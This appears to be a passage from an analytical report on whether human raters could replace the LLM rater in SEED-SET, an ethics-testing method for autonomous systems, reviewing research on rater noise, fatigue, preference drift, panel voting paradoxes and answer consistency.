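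The table shows how the rater's answers depend on λ when one plan is better than the other by 1 unit of utility. The last column gives the calculated number of times a tester would have to repeat the question for the majority answer to be right with 95% probability.

| λ | Picks the better plan | Expected flip rate | Repetitions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 8% | 3 |
| 1 | 76% | 24% | 9 |
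| 2 | 64% | 36% | about 35 |

Four times as much noise thus requires almost twelve times as many answers. SEED-SET combines answers about similar plans instead of repeating questions, but a noisy rater slows it down for the same reason. The gap between plans may also be smaller than 1, because part of the search rule favours plans on which the rater's view is hard to predict. Plans B and C in the example above differ by only 0.1 on the developers' formula. Even at the lowest noise level in the table, a rater whose preferences follow that formula would pick the better plan only 56% of the time.

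A value of λ that suits an LLM may be badly wrong for people. An LLM that applies a threshold to printed numbers should rarely depart from its rule, and the departures may have little to do with the size of the utility gap. Its answer can reverse when the difference in coverage goes from 0.49 to 0.51. People are more likely to change their answers when two plans seem about equally good. How often each kind of rater changes its answer has to be measured.

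Suppose a person means to pick the better of two plans, by a margin of 1, but picks the other by mistake. If the software assumes a λ of 0.5, it treats that answer as evidence of almost 12 to 1 that the person has an equally strong preference for the other plan. If it assumes a λ of 2, the same mistake counts as evidence of less than 2 to 1.

The software can estimate the noise from the answers themselves. SEED-SET's search is built on BoTorch, an open-source library that includes a pairwise preference model. This model fixes the noise at 1 and scales the utilities instead, which is equivalent because only the ratio of the two matters. A new run with people would therefore adjust to them without any new code. But SEED-SET starts with only ten random pairs, and ten answers are hardly enough to distinguish a careless rater from one with unusual tastes. The model also uses one noise level for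 the whole session, so it can't account for a rater whose attention varies.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, simulated a robot that learns a person's goals from feedback. They found that overestimating the person's accuracy hurt the robot's learning more than underestimating it. They advise assuming more noise when in doubt. They also propose a calibration step in which the tester gives people a known goal and measures how often they depart from it.

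When the researchers tried this calibration with seven people, it helped the robot learn from demonstrations, which participants had to give with deliberately slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because the participants answered almost all of those well. This is weak evidence that human raters can choose accurately between two options. But the participants were pursuing a goal that the researchers had assigned, much as the LLM in SEED-SET follows its written rule. The same calibration can't measure how noisily a resident expresses their own values, because the tester doesn't know the right answers. The tester would have to repeat some questions, or estimate the noise and the values together from more answers.

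### Raters with something at stake

The search relies on raters who report their true preferences and whose preferences don't change. Parashar and colleagues also assume that the simulator computes every outcome that matters. These assumptions are easy to defend for an LLM, because the tester wrote its preferences into the prompt, but harder to defend for people.

People who live with the result may have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. A resident of an underserved area might prefer the cheaper plan when the gain in coverage is small. But if they know that their answers steer the search, they may pick the plan with more coverage every time. The software would then treat cost as irrelevant to them and find more of the plans they want officials to see. Repeating the questions wouldn't expose this tactic, because someone who really does care only about coverage would give the same answers.

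People may also care about things that aren't on the list, such as who will own the batteries or whether the work will bring local jobs. The fire-rescue prompt includes an instruction to the LLM not to create its own rules. A survey could include the same instruction, but respondents may still infer from the numbers, for instance, that a cheap plan uses poor equipment. Their answers would then depend partly on a quantity that the software isn't given.

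### When preferences change during the test

In active learning, software chooses each question based on earlier answers, which normally takes fewer questions than selecting them at random. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined whether this holds for moral questions. They had reason to doubt it, because psychologists have found that people often form their views on an unfamiliar dilemma while answering. In one study of who should get a donated kidney, many participants weighed the patients' characteristics differently from one day to the next, and on some repeated questions 10 to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

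Keswani's team tested the idea on simulated raters. Each rater had weights for 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 comparisons. The software then predicted the rater's choices on 1,000 new pairs. The researchers compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. The Bayesian kind picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the rater, as the second term in SEED-SET's search rule does.

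Some of the simulated raters changed their feature weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 answers. One group dropped every feature except the most important, as people do to save effort. Another began with one feature and added the rest, and a third switched to entirely new weights. Active learning did better than random questions before the change. With five features, the Bayesian method overtook random questions again within about 20 comparisons, even after a complete switch. With ten features and a late change, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions based on answers that no longer applied.

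Keswani and colleagues also distinguish two sources of noise. A rater may have fixed weights but make mistakes when answering, which is how SEED-SET's formula describes a rater. The Bayesian method still did better than random questions in this case, even when the mistakes were large. Alternatively, the weights themselves may vary between questions, so that a person cares more about cost in one comparison and more about coverage in another. In that case, active learning lost its advantage at almost every noise level tested. A tester would find it hard to tell which problem a panel had, because both lead raters to change their answers when a question is repeated.

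The software also did poorly when its model of the rater was wrong. It was built on a model in which people add up weighted features, but some of the simulated raters followed if-then rules, gave a feature more weight when another was present, or used information that the software didn't have. The less a rater fit the model, the less active learning helped.

These results don't show that SEED-SET would fail with people. The grid test has only four outcomes, so it is closer to the simulations in which the Bayesian method recovered. SEED-SET's preference model can also fit curves and combinations that a simple weighted sum can't. In addition, SEED-SET looks for plans that the rater will like, while Keswani's team measured how well the software predicted choices of every kind. Parashar and colleagues attribute the poor performance of the other active method from Keswani's paper in their own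 tests to that difference in purpose.

All of Keswani's raters were simulated, so the results don't show how often real people change in these ways. The paper suggests remedies such as discarding a rater's first answers or giving recent ones more weight. These remedies work best if the tester knows beforehand how the raters will behave, and each would change the pipeline.

### From one rater to a panel

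SEED-SET fits one utility function per run, which assumes a single rater. A panel has many raters, and the obvious way to combine their answers into a single "1" or "2" is to have them vote on each pair.

Voting can bring the cycle back even if every voter is consistent. Take plans A, B and C again and imagine three raters. A community advocate wants coverage and ranks them A, B, C. An engineer thinks B is the best compromise and A a waste of money, and ranks them B, C, A. A budget officer likes the cheapest plan, but believes that if the utility is going to spend money it should do the job properly, so ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the panel prefers A to B (the advocate and the budget officer), B to C (the advocate and the engineer) and C to A (the engineer and the budget officer). The panel as a whole therefore has no utility function, although each member does. Political scientists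 call this Condorcet's paradox.

A panel's majority votes would never go in a circle if all three raters arranged the plans on the same line from cheap to thorough and liked a plan less the further it was from their favourite. The budget officer breaks that pattern by liking both ends better than the middle. Raters are less likely to agree on one line when they have four outcomes to consider.

A tester could skip the vote and enter every individual answer, but the software would then treat disagreement as noise. Suppose 76 out of 100 people firmly prefer plan 1 and 24 just as firmly prefer plan 2. Their answers look the same as those of one hesitant person who prefers plan 1 by 1 unit of utility at a λ of 1 and picks it 76% of the time. The model would estimate a mild preference that may belong to nobody on the panel and count the 24 answers for plan 2 as errors. If those 24 people were the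 customers in the underserved area, the estimate would hide the kind of conflict the test is supposed to find.

The developers' own trial with four stakeholder groups avoided these problems because a single LLM did all the rating and was instructed to find a fair balance. A human panel could do something similar by discussing each pair until it agreed, but that would take much longer. The tester could also run the whole test once per person. That would keep the disagreements visible, but a panel of 30 would need 30 runs, and officials would have 30 sets of plans to compare.

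## Whether human raters tire

Running the test separately for each panel member helps only if each one stays careful to the end. Parashar's warning in MIT News was about people who had seen "hundreds or thousands of scenarios". Each comparison shows two scenarios, so the low end of that range is about 100 comparisons, and a single run may be shorter than that.

### How many comparisons a run takes

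The text of the SEED-SET paper doesn't state how many rounds follow the ten random pairs at the start of a run. However, for the trial with four stakeholder groups, Parashar and colleagues plotted the last 40 plans that the search produced. At two plans per round, the search must have lasted at least 20 rounds, for a total of at least 30 comparisons including the opening pairs. The project page *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?* has two browser demonstrations, with settings of 30 and 25, which are probably numbers of rounds. If they are, and the demonstrations also open with ten pairs, they need 40 and 35 comparisons.

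If 40 comparisons are enough, a person who takes 30 seconds over each will finish in 20 minutes. A thousand comparisons would take more than eight hours. The published runs may have been longer than 40 comparisons, and a test with more outcomes would probably need more answers.

The developers' research required a very large number of comparisons. Their TrueSkill check had the LLM judge every pair in a sample of plans, and it covered each search method and each random start. A sample of N plans makes N(N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 50 plans make 1,225. No human panel would want to judge that many. But a community advocate testing one grid wouldn't have to, because these comparisons are for evaluating the search method, not using it.

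### How tiredness shows in the answers

Tired raters may make more mistakes. They may also start to satisfice, survey researchers' term for taking shortcuts that are just good enough to get through a questionnaire. People who satisfice rush, skip the instructions or pick an option because of its position on the screen.

*Respondent Fatigue in Choice-Based Conjoint* (2024), a conference talk from Sawtooth Software, which sells software for choice surveys, reported three studies of 32 questions each, at different levels of complexity. It looked for fatigue by asking respondents whether they were tired, by including trap questions to catch those who weren't reading, and by checking how well a statistical model could still explain respondents' choices. The talk concluded that fatigue exists but has limited consequences for practitioners.

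The statistical check is the most common in academic work. Researchers write the utility that a person sees in an option at question t as

U = α_t × V + ε

Here V is the part of the utility that the option's features explain, and ε is random error of a fixed size. Researchers call α_t the scale and usually set it to 1 for the first question. When the scale falls, answers depend less on the features and more on the error. A scale of 0.5 is equivalent to doubling λ, the noise level in SEED-SET's preference model. In the earlier example, doubling λ from 1 to 2 reduced the share of answers for the better plan from 76% to 64%.

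Checking for a falling scale reveals mistakes and random clicking, but it can miss other shortcuts. Suppose a rater cares about both coverage and cost, but gets bored halfway through and then looks only at cost. Their answers become easier to predict, so the scale may even rise while the answers stop reflecting what the rater wants. To catch this, researchers also have to check whether the weights on the features change during the session.

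Neither check works well on the record of an ordinary SEED-SET run, because the software chooses the questions. Late in the run, it tends to propose plans that the rater will probably like, and two good plans are harder to tell apart than two random ones. Even a rater who never tired would therefore seem noisier toward the end. Choice surveys avoid this problem by randomizing the question order for each person.

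### Surveys with up to 30 questions

In 2015, 4,921 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, each earned $1.25 for judging 30 pairs of hypothetical American presidential candidates. The question was much like SEED-SET's, because each pair appeared as a table of features and the respondent picked one candidate. The table had between four and 20 features, depending on the respondent, and always included party and education.

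If people had stopped reading, these two features would have had less and less effect on their choices:

| Pair | Effect of party on the chance of being picked | Effect of education | Share of the variation in choices that the two explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 26 points | 19 points | 10.4% |
| 2nd | 24 points | 15 points | 7.9% |
| 30th | 23 points | 14 points | 7.5% |

Nearly all of the decline from the first pair to the last happens between the first pair and the second. Fatigue is unlikely to explain most of it, because one question isn't enough to tire people. A sample of 1,613 people from a commercial survey panel, who probably had less practice with surveys than the Mechanical Turk workers, gave similar results.

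In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) examined five sets of travel surveys from four countries, with about 7,000 respondents. Each person answered 8 to 16 questions in random order. In Sydney, for example, 442 drivers each chose 16 times between three routes that differed in tolls, running costs, time spent in free-flowing and slow traffic, and how much the journey time varied.

The scale did not decline steadily in any of the surveys, and in some samples it rose. In one of three groups of Atlanta drivers, for example, answers became less noisy after the fourth question. Letting the scale vary between questions also made almost no difference to the estimates of what people would pay to save time. Hess and colleagues conclude that researchers have probably overstated the problem of fatigue. They were challenging a 1994 paper by Bradley and Daly (Daly is an author of both papers),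 which found a significant fall in scale over a survey of up to 16 questions. Other researchers had cited it for years as a reason to keep surveys short, although its evidence on fatigue came from a single survey.

The scale can drop sharply without any loss of attention. This happened after the first question among 1,725 non-commuters in the Danish data. So many of them picked the option on the left in that question that travel time had no significant effect on their choice, which made their answers easy to predict. The scale fell once they began to compare the options properly.

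For SEED-SET, the start of a session may therefore be a bigger problem than the end. A rater who is still working out what the numbers mean, or who tends to press "1", will skew the search from its first rounds.

### Studies that do find fatigue

The evidence is mixed. According to the literature review in Hess and colleagues' paper, Phillips and colleagues (2002) found noisier answers in the second half of a 12-question survey. Caussade and colleagues (2005) found that people improved over the first nine questions and then got worse, and Hu (2006) found the same pattern with a turning point after the sixth. But Bateman and colleagues (2008) found that the last of 16 questions gave the most reliable answers and the middle questions gave the least reliable.

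These results suggest that respondents tire at different points in different surveys. The subject, the layout and the respondents' motivation probably all matter, and whether people respond by post or online may matter too. *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments* (Savage and Waldman, 2008) compared postal and online respondents to a survey about high-speed internet service. Only the online respondents' answers got worse as they went on. This may be partly because people can put down a postal questionnaire and return to it later.

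People also differ within the same survey. *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments* (Campbell, Boeri and colleagues, 2015) used interviews with 624 adults in Ireland and Northern Ireland. Each person answered 16 questions about paying higher taxes to save up to five kinds of rare fish in a lake. They knew there would be a series of questions, but not how many.

Assuming that everyone behaved alike, Campbell and colleagues estimated that the scale was about 12% lower in the last four questions than in the previous four. This small drop would reduce the share of answers for the better plan in the earlier example from 76% to about 73%.

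Campbell and colleagues then used the model to sort respondents into groups. Some gave stable answers throughout, while for others, preferences or the noise in their answers changed early in the survey, late in it, or both. About two-thirds were stable. Most of the others changed both early and late, which Campbell and colleagues interpret as learning followed by fatigue.

The model can detect that someone's last answers differ from their middle ones, but it can't show why. Someone who reconsiders after 12 questions how much a fish is worth would look much like someone who has lost interest. Campbell and colleagues chose where to divide the survey by trying several divisions and using one that generally fitted the data best, so the timing of any change is uncertain.

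Still, the result is a reason not to rely on averages. A survey of 600 people can tolerate a minority who tire because the rest outnumber them, but a SEED-SET run with only one rater can't. If the Irish figures applied to such a run, there would be about a one in three chance that the rater's answers would shift during the session.

### Longer sessions and harder questions

Surveys with 16, 30 or 32 questions are a fair guide to a SEED-SET run of 40 comparisons, but not to one of several hundred. In the longest experiment reviewed by Hess and colleagues, which had 96 questions, Brazell and Louviere (1996) found that scale rose for a while and then declined. Ardeshiri, Sampson and Swait (2019), in *Seasonality Effects on Consumers' Preferences Over Quality Attributes of Different Beef Products*, quote Louviere's later view that people will do "dozens (even hundreds)" of such questions, but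 being willing to finish them doesn't mean answering them carefully. Parashar's claim about thousands of scenarios may well be true, but these surveys are too short to test it.

The respondents and topics also differ from SEED-SET's. Most people can compare presidential candidates or journey times without much explanation, but few have weighed a voltage-fairness score against a resilience score. Utility commissioners would understand the scores better, but they are busy and probably less patient with repetitive questions than people who take surveys for money.

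One of the surveys in *Not bored yet* suggests that difficult trade-offs tire people sooner. In it, 397 people each made 15 choices about rail travel: five between time and cost, five between time and safety, and five between safety and cost. The answers about safety were noisier, and the gap seemed to widen later in the survey. Hess and colleagues mention that people may have become less engaged with the harder questions, but doubt it because the survey as a whole showed no loss of attention. A choice between coverage for underserved areas and cost is more like the safety questions than the ones about time and cost.

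Difficulty can also bias answers in one direction, which is worse than making them noisier. Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, had 300 people choose repeatedly between taking a sum of money and giving a sum to someone else. One group saw the two amounts, and the other had to work them out by addition. The people who had to add paid less attention to the size of the amounts and gave money away more often. The additions shifted their answers in a similar way when they only had to say which of two numbers was larger, so much of the apparent generosity was probably a misjudgement of the numbers.

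Fatigue could produce a similar bias if it makes numbers harder to take in, though Witzig's participants weren't necessarily tired. Because SEED-SET's preference model treats errors as equally likely in either direction, it would count that bias as a real preference. The question format would make this worse, because the grid prompt gives each outcome to as many as five decimal places. A person would find eight such numbers tedious by the tenth pair, though an LLM has no trouble with them.

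### Whether an LLM has an equivalent

The developers' claim that LLMs don't suffer from decision fatigue is correct if the tester sends each comparison as a separate request. The published grid prompt allows this because it is self-contained. The model then has no record of earlier comparisons, so a question's position in the run can't affect the answer.

If the tester instead puts many comparisons into one long conversation, for instance to avoid repeating the instructions, the model reads its earlier answers along with each new question. In the grid test, those answers would include a written justification for every choice, because the prompt asks for one. An early remark that a coverage difference of 0.4 is "negligible" could influence how the model treats the next difference of that size.

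In *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, Ham, Imai and Janson (2022) distinguish carry-over effects from fatigue and offer a statistical test for each. With carry-over, an answer depends on the earlier questions as well as the current one, whereas with fatigue, people answer differently because they have already answered so many. Human raters are open to both because a tester can't clear their memory between questions. With an LLM, a tester can prevent carry-over by starting a new session for each question, but must then send the instructions again each time.

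### Shorter sessions and a decisive experiment

Some remedies for human raters are simple. A tester could round the numbers, and could begin with practice pairs that the software ignores, so that the first answers it uses come from someone who understands the task. A run of 40 comparisons could also include a break. Spreading a run over several days is riskier, because people's priorities can change from one day to the next, as they did in the kidney study.

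The standard solution in choice surveys is to split the questions among many people. Ardeshiri and colleagues had 200 questions about beef, each comparing four products. They divided the questions into 50 sets of four and gave one set to each of 946 Americans, so each question received about 19 answers.

This works because the researchers had written all 200 questions beforehand and wanted to know about consumers in general. SEED-SET, by contrast, writes each question after receiving the previous answer. Ten people could share a run of 40 comparisons by answering four each, but the software would treat every change of person as the same rater changing their mind. Keswani and colleagues' simulations suggest that such changes can cancel the benefit of choosing questions adaptively. Sharing a run is therefore safest when the raters want much the same thing, as engineers from one company might.

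A direct test of the developers' claim would give people a long session of grid comparisons, perhaps 300, in random order. Some pairs throughout the session would have one plan that is better on all four outcomes. Anyone who reads the numbers should pick that plan, whatever their values, so the error rate on these pairs would measure attention. These pairs wouldn't reveal whether a rater had started to look only at cost, because the better plan is also cheaper. The session would also need some pairs with a trade-off that appear both early and late, to show whether the rater's priorities had changed.

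The number of people needed depends on how much fatigue the researchers want to detect. Suppose fresh raters get 5% of the attention pairs wrong. If fatigue lowered the scale by 12%, as in the Irish survey, the error rate would rise to about 7%. For an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 1,500 answers from the early part of the session and another 1,500 from the late part. If each person judged ten attention pairs in each part, that would take about 150 people, or three quarters of all the utility commissioners in the country.

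Severe fatigue would be much easier to detect. If the noise doubled, the error rate would rise to about 20%, and 70 answers from each part would be enough. In principle, seven people could supply them, although a careful researcher would recruit more because people differ. A small panel of commissioners or engineers could show whether long sessions make their answers useless, even if it couldn't detect a slight decline. The researchers could give an LLM the same 300 comparisons, once as separate requests and once in a single conversation, to find out whether its answers also change as the conversation goes on.

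## Whether people give the same answer twice

A rested, attentive rater may still pick plan 1 on Monday and plan 2 on Thursday. Researchers have measured how often people change their answers like this, using a question structured much like a SEED-SET comparison. They describe two patients by a short list of features and ask which should get the only available kidney.

### The same patients in ten sessions

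The day-to-day changes in kidney decisions mentioned earlier come from two experiments by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They recruited 30 people for the first and 82 for the second, and asked them to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and in the second experiment they appeared twice per session. The researchers swapped the patients' sides at random and changed the order of their features, so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeated pairs. Many participants dropped out, and the results cover the 19 people in the first experiment and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

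Three of the six pairs were meant to be easy. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and could work 30 hours a week, while patient B would gain 10 years and couldn't work at all. The other three were meant to divide people. In one of these, patient A had an elderly dependent and had waited longer, but patient B would gain twice as many years.

| Experiment | Flip rate on easy pairs | Flip rate on hard pairs |
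|---|---|---|
| First (19 people) | 1% or less | 5–10% |
| Second (52 people) | 1% or less | 12–14% |

Boerstler and colleagues give a range of 10 to 18% for the hard pairs in their abstract, but their tabulated results are lower. People also differed widely in consistency. Five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six pairs, while a few answered a hard pair almost at random.

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. In the second experiment, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one pair, for example, they averaged 13.7 seconds for those answers, compared with 9.1 for their usual one. Accidental selections don't explain the changes either, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. The amount of information doesn't explain them, since one of the easy pairs differed on all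 five features and people still gave their usual answer 99% of the time.

The best explanation the researchers found for the changed answers was that some choices were nearly tied. They estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and added the weights into a priority score for each patient. On the hard pairs, the closer a person's scores for the two patients were, the more often that person changed their answer.

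SEED-SET's preference model assumes the same pattern, with most errors occurring where the rater values two plans almost equally, which supports using the model with people. But the search also selects pairs on which the rater's view is hard to predict, so a human rater in a real run would probably flip about as often as people do on hard pairs. Each flip would do limited harm, because the person would like the two plans about equally.

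### A larger study with harder pairs

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar design but recruited many more people (1,410). They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of child dependents. Participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, and six pairs appeared twice in each session.

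Average flip rates ranged from about 6% to 20% across pairs. They were lowest for two pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and higher for the four pairs in which the features were evenly split. People flipped more often if they took more features into account and, to a lesser extent, if they took longer to answer.

These figures come from the 404 people who completed at least three sessions without failing an attention check, and exclude the other 1,006 recruits. People who skip sessions or fail attention checks are probably less consistent raters, so people on a panel recruited without these filters might change their answers more often.

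### Why a few repeats make a rater look better

The flip rate is the share of answers that differ from the rater's more frequent one. When a tester asks a question only a few times, this measure makes an erratic rater look more consistent than they are. Suppose a rater tosses a coin for every answer, and the tester asks each question twice. Half the time the two answers match, which gives a flip rate of 0%, and half the time they differ, which gives 50%. The average is 25%, even though the rater has no preference.

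The table extends the calculation to more repeats.

| Times asked | Average flip rate of a rater who answers at random | Chance of appearing perfectly consistent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 34% | 3% |
| 10 | 38% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 41% | under 0.001% |
| 50 | 44% | under 0.001% |

Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair six to ten times, and Boerstler's second experiment showed each up to 20 times. The averages in these studies are probably not far off, because the bias is small for people who mostly agree with themselves. After six answers, someone whose true flip rate is 14% would show 13.8% on average, while someone whose true rate is 30% would show 27%. The bias is therefore largest for inconsistent raters, the ones a tester would most want to identify. It also makes comparing a person who answered six times with a machine that answered 50 times unfair.

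A tester can avoid the problem by counting how often two answers to the same question match. A rater who answers by tossing a coin will give matching answers half the time on average, however many times the question is repeated.

### What inconsistent answers do to a survey's results

Political scientists use this matching measure for conjoint surveys, which ask people to choose between two options, each described by a list of randomly chosen features. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) reran eight published studies on subjects such as immigration, housing developments and climate agreements, using new American respondents. Each person answered five questions and then the first one again, with the positions of the two options swapped.

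When a question was repeated, people picked the same option 77% of the time on average, and between 73% and 81% in the individual studies. None of the 9,472 respondents across the team's surveys reported noticing the repeated question. In a separate survey that repeated its questions after about a week, people gave the same answer 79.5% of the time on conjoint questions and 87 to 97% of the time on ordinary questions about party and policy.

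A match rate of 77% sounds much worse than the kidney studies' flip rates, but it describes about the same amount of inconsistency. Clayton and colleagues assume that each answer has a probability τ of being the opposite of what the person really prefers. Two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

match rate = (1 − τ)² + τ²

A match rate of 77% corresponds to an error rate τ of about 13%, which is close to the flip rate on hard pairs in Boerstler's second experiment. At that error rate, about five answers in a SEED-SET run of 40 comparisons would be wrong.

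Errors of this kind don't cancel out, even in a large panel. Suppose that 70% of a panel prefers the plan with better coverage and that τ is 15%. Of the 70%, most answer correctly, which contributes 59.5 percentage points. Of the 30% who prefer the other plan, some choose the better-covered one by mistake, which adds 4.5 points. The survey therefore reports 64%. With τ known, the researcher can undo this:

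corrected share = (observed share − τ) ÷ (1 − 2τ)

In the example, (0.64 − 0.15) ÷ 0.70 gives the original 70%. The correction always moves a percentage away from 50%, so without it a panel looks more evenly divided than it is.

Comparisons between groups are less predictable, because some groups answer less consistently than others. Clayton and colleagues often found lower match rates among younger, non-white and male respondents. When they corrected each group separately in the eight studies, about 82% of the differences between groups grew, 12% shrank and 5% changed direction. In one study, men and women had differed by four percentage points in their views of immigrants who had previously entered without authorisation. After correction, the difference was half a point and no longer statistically significant. A tester comparing community representatives with engineers would need to repeat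 some questions in both groups.

Researchers can estimate τ even from an old survey that repeated no questions. For every pair of questions that the same person answered, they count the features that differ between the two questions and check whether the person's choices match. They then plot the match rate against the number of differing features. Extending the line to zero differences estimates the match rate for identical questions. In all eight studies, this estimate was close to the rate that the team measured directly.

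The correction assumes that errors are unrelated to what people prefer, and the kidney studies give some reason to doubt this. Clayton's team supports the assumption with tests in which the match rate hardly varied with the features shown, but in the kidney studies it varied a lot. Both findings may be right. Few randomly generated pairs are as lopsided as the easy kidney pairs, and a choice that is close for one respondent may be obvious to another, so averaging over respondents hides the difference. The most detailed of Clayton's tests also had only about 50 to 100 people per pair, too few to rule out differences of several percentage points.

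The correction has a more basic limit for SEED-SET because it adjusts the percentages for a whole panel without identifying which answers were wrong, and the software needs individual answers to choose the next pair. A tester could still repeat a few pairs to check whether the preference model's noise level is realistic. With ten repeats from one rater, a match rate of 77% would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way, so the estimate would have to come from a group of similar raters.

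### Changing an answer and changing the rule behind it

Someone who answers the same question differently the second time may have applied the same rule less carefully, or may have adopted a different rule, for example by deciding that dependents matter more than they had thought. Keswani and colleagues call changes in single answers response instability and changes in the rule model instability.

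The researchers cannot observe a person's rule directly, so they estimate it by fitting one statistical model to the 60 answers the person gave in one session and another to the answers from a different session. They then use both models to predict the person's choices on thousands of new pairs. If the predictions often differ, the person's rule may have changed.

Boerstler and colleagues found that two models of the same person, each fitted to 60 answers from a different session, agreed on about 80% of new pairs. Some of the disagreement arises because 60 answers aren't enough to determine a person's rule exactly. When the researchers simulated raters who followed one fixed rule without mistakes, the models from different sessions agreed on only 88 to 89% of pairs. The real participants therefore scored seven to nine points below perfectly consistent raters.

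Models of two different people agreed on 73 to 75% of pairs, so people seemed to agree with themselves only about six points more than with strangers. This gap understates how consistent people are, because the researchers built the models for comparing strangers from all of each person's sessions. Those models had several times more data and were less noisy as a result. With only one session per person, strangers' models would probably have agreed less.

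Keswani and colleagues also compared models fitted to different sessions, and corrected their agreement for chance as Cohen's kappa does. Random mistakes can lower the corrected agreement even if a person's rule never changes, because they distort the model fitted to each session. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, which is better evidence of real change because random mistakes should lower agreement as much after two days as after ten. But the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

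The team also divided the 404 participants at the median on both measures. The 147 people in the more stable half on both relied increasingly over the sessions on the feature that mattered most to them. The 153 in the less stable half on both used many features and kept changing how much weight they gave each one. Another 55 often changed their answers on individual pairs, although their estimated rules stayed fairly constant. They also weighed many features, but took longer over each pair than the 153 did.

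### The effect on models trained on the answers

Keswani and colleagues then trained three kinds of model to predict people's choices and tested them on answers they had held back. All three did worse on people who were unstable on both measures than on people who were stable on both. The difference ranged from 5 points, for a version of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model) trained on everyone's answers together, to 16 points, for a small neural network trained separately on each person's answers.

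The paper gives this gap as "5-16%", but the figures are percentage points because they are differences between error rates. If a model is wrong on 12% of a stable person's answers, an increase of 16 percentage points would raise its error rate to 28%, while an increase of 16% would raise it to only about 14%.

Some of the extra error is unavoidable. If a person gives the opposite of their real preference 15% of the time, even a perfect model of that preference would fail to predict 15% of their answers. The gap therefore doesn't show that the models learned the wrong values. But for the least stable group, errors also tended to increase the further a question came after the training data, as one would expect if some of these people's preferences had changed.

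### Which answer should count

Suppose a commissioner sees the same two grid plans six times during a long test and answers A, A, A, A, B, B, while a colleague answers A, B, A, A, B, A. Both have a flip rate of 33%, but the commissioner seems to have changed their mind and the colleague seems unsure. The commissioner's sequence is weak evidence of a change of mind, because two B answers placed at random among six would both come at the end one time in 15.

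The conjoint results suggest that noise is much more common than a considered change of mind. People gave a different answer 23% of the time when asked the same question again within moments, which left little time for reflection. In the survey with a week's gap, their answers changed about 20% of the time. If reflection caused many of the changes, one would expect more of them after a week. However, the surveys differed in other ways, and a utility commissioner studying a difficult trade-off for the first time may well learn something from it.

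Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, both or neither, and conclude that it depends on why the preference changed. Many of their participants simplified their rule as the sessions went on, and their choices fit two explanations. If they simplified because they were tired, the earlier answers are a better guide to what they value. But people also work out their views by making choices, and if that is why they simplified, their later answers should count.

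People sometimes change their answers without changing their views. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who thinks two patients have equal claims may pick either, and so may pick differently on different days. This does little harm in a search for grid plans, since either plan suits that rater. It is more troubling when the choice decides who gets a kidney, because the outcome matters to the patients even if the rater has no preference.

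Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices, but their own data give some cause for caution. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them, and these ratings matched their choices least well among those who answered most consistently. These people tended to use only a few features but report that more had mattered. The difference between groups was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

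The most defensible approach for a preference test is to show raters their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. If they choose one, that answer should count, whether it came first or last. If they can't, the test should record no clear preference. Some people may pick an answer just to appear consistent, so the question needs to make clear that changing their mind is acceptable.

SEED-SET would need changes to work this way. Parashar and colleagues assume a user's criterion stays fixed, so the software treats two conflicting answers as noise around a single preference. A tester could delete the answer the rater had rejected, but it would already have influenced which plans the search examined.

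### How consistent experts are

The kidney participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and both research teams note that doctors might answer differently. Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues (2024) tested experts on a more technical question in *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*. They asked five radiologists and a radiologist in training to judge the quality of abdominal CT scans. The six raters judged two sets of 50 scans, at least two weeks apart. Half of the scans were in both sets, so the researchers could compare each rater's judgements with their own earlier ones.

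The raters judged each set of 50 scans in two ways. They scored every scan from 1 to 5, and they also repeatedly chose the better of two scans until the software could rank all 50. A sorting method reduced the 1,225 possible pairs to about 220, on the assumption that a rater who preferred scan A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C.

Hoeijmakers and colleagues measured self-agreement with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 means total agreement and 0 means none. The six raters ranged from 0.01 to 0.61 when they gave scores and from 0.08 to 0.83 when they compared pairs. Four agreed with themselves much more when they compared pairs, including one who went from 0.27 to 0.83. A fifth did about equally well with both methods, and the sixth fell from 0.34 to 0.08.

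These figures are imprecise because they depend on only 25 scans per rater. All 25 were originals made with the same settings, so they may have differed little in quality. Still, the results give no reason to assume that experience makes a rater consistent. The raters had four to 13 years of experience, and some ranked the same scans very differently two weeks later. Utility commissioners might be more or less consistent, since judging a scan's sharpness has little in common with judging what a utility owes its rural customers.

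### The studies behind SEED-SET's claim

The radiology study is one of two that Parashar and colleagues cite as evidence that pairwise questions get consistent answers. When they varied the LLM and its settings, SEED-SET's results hardly changed. They attribute this to using pairwise comparisons, which they say "eliminates uncertainty from self-inconsistency".

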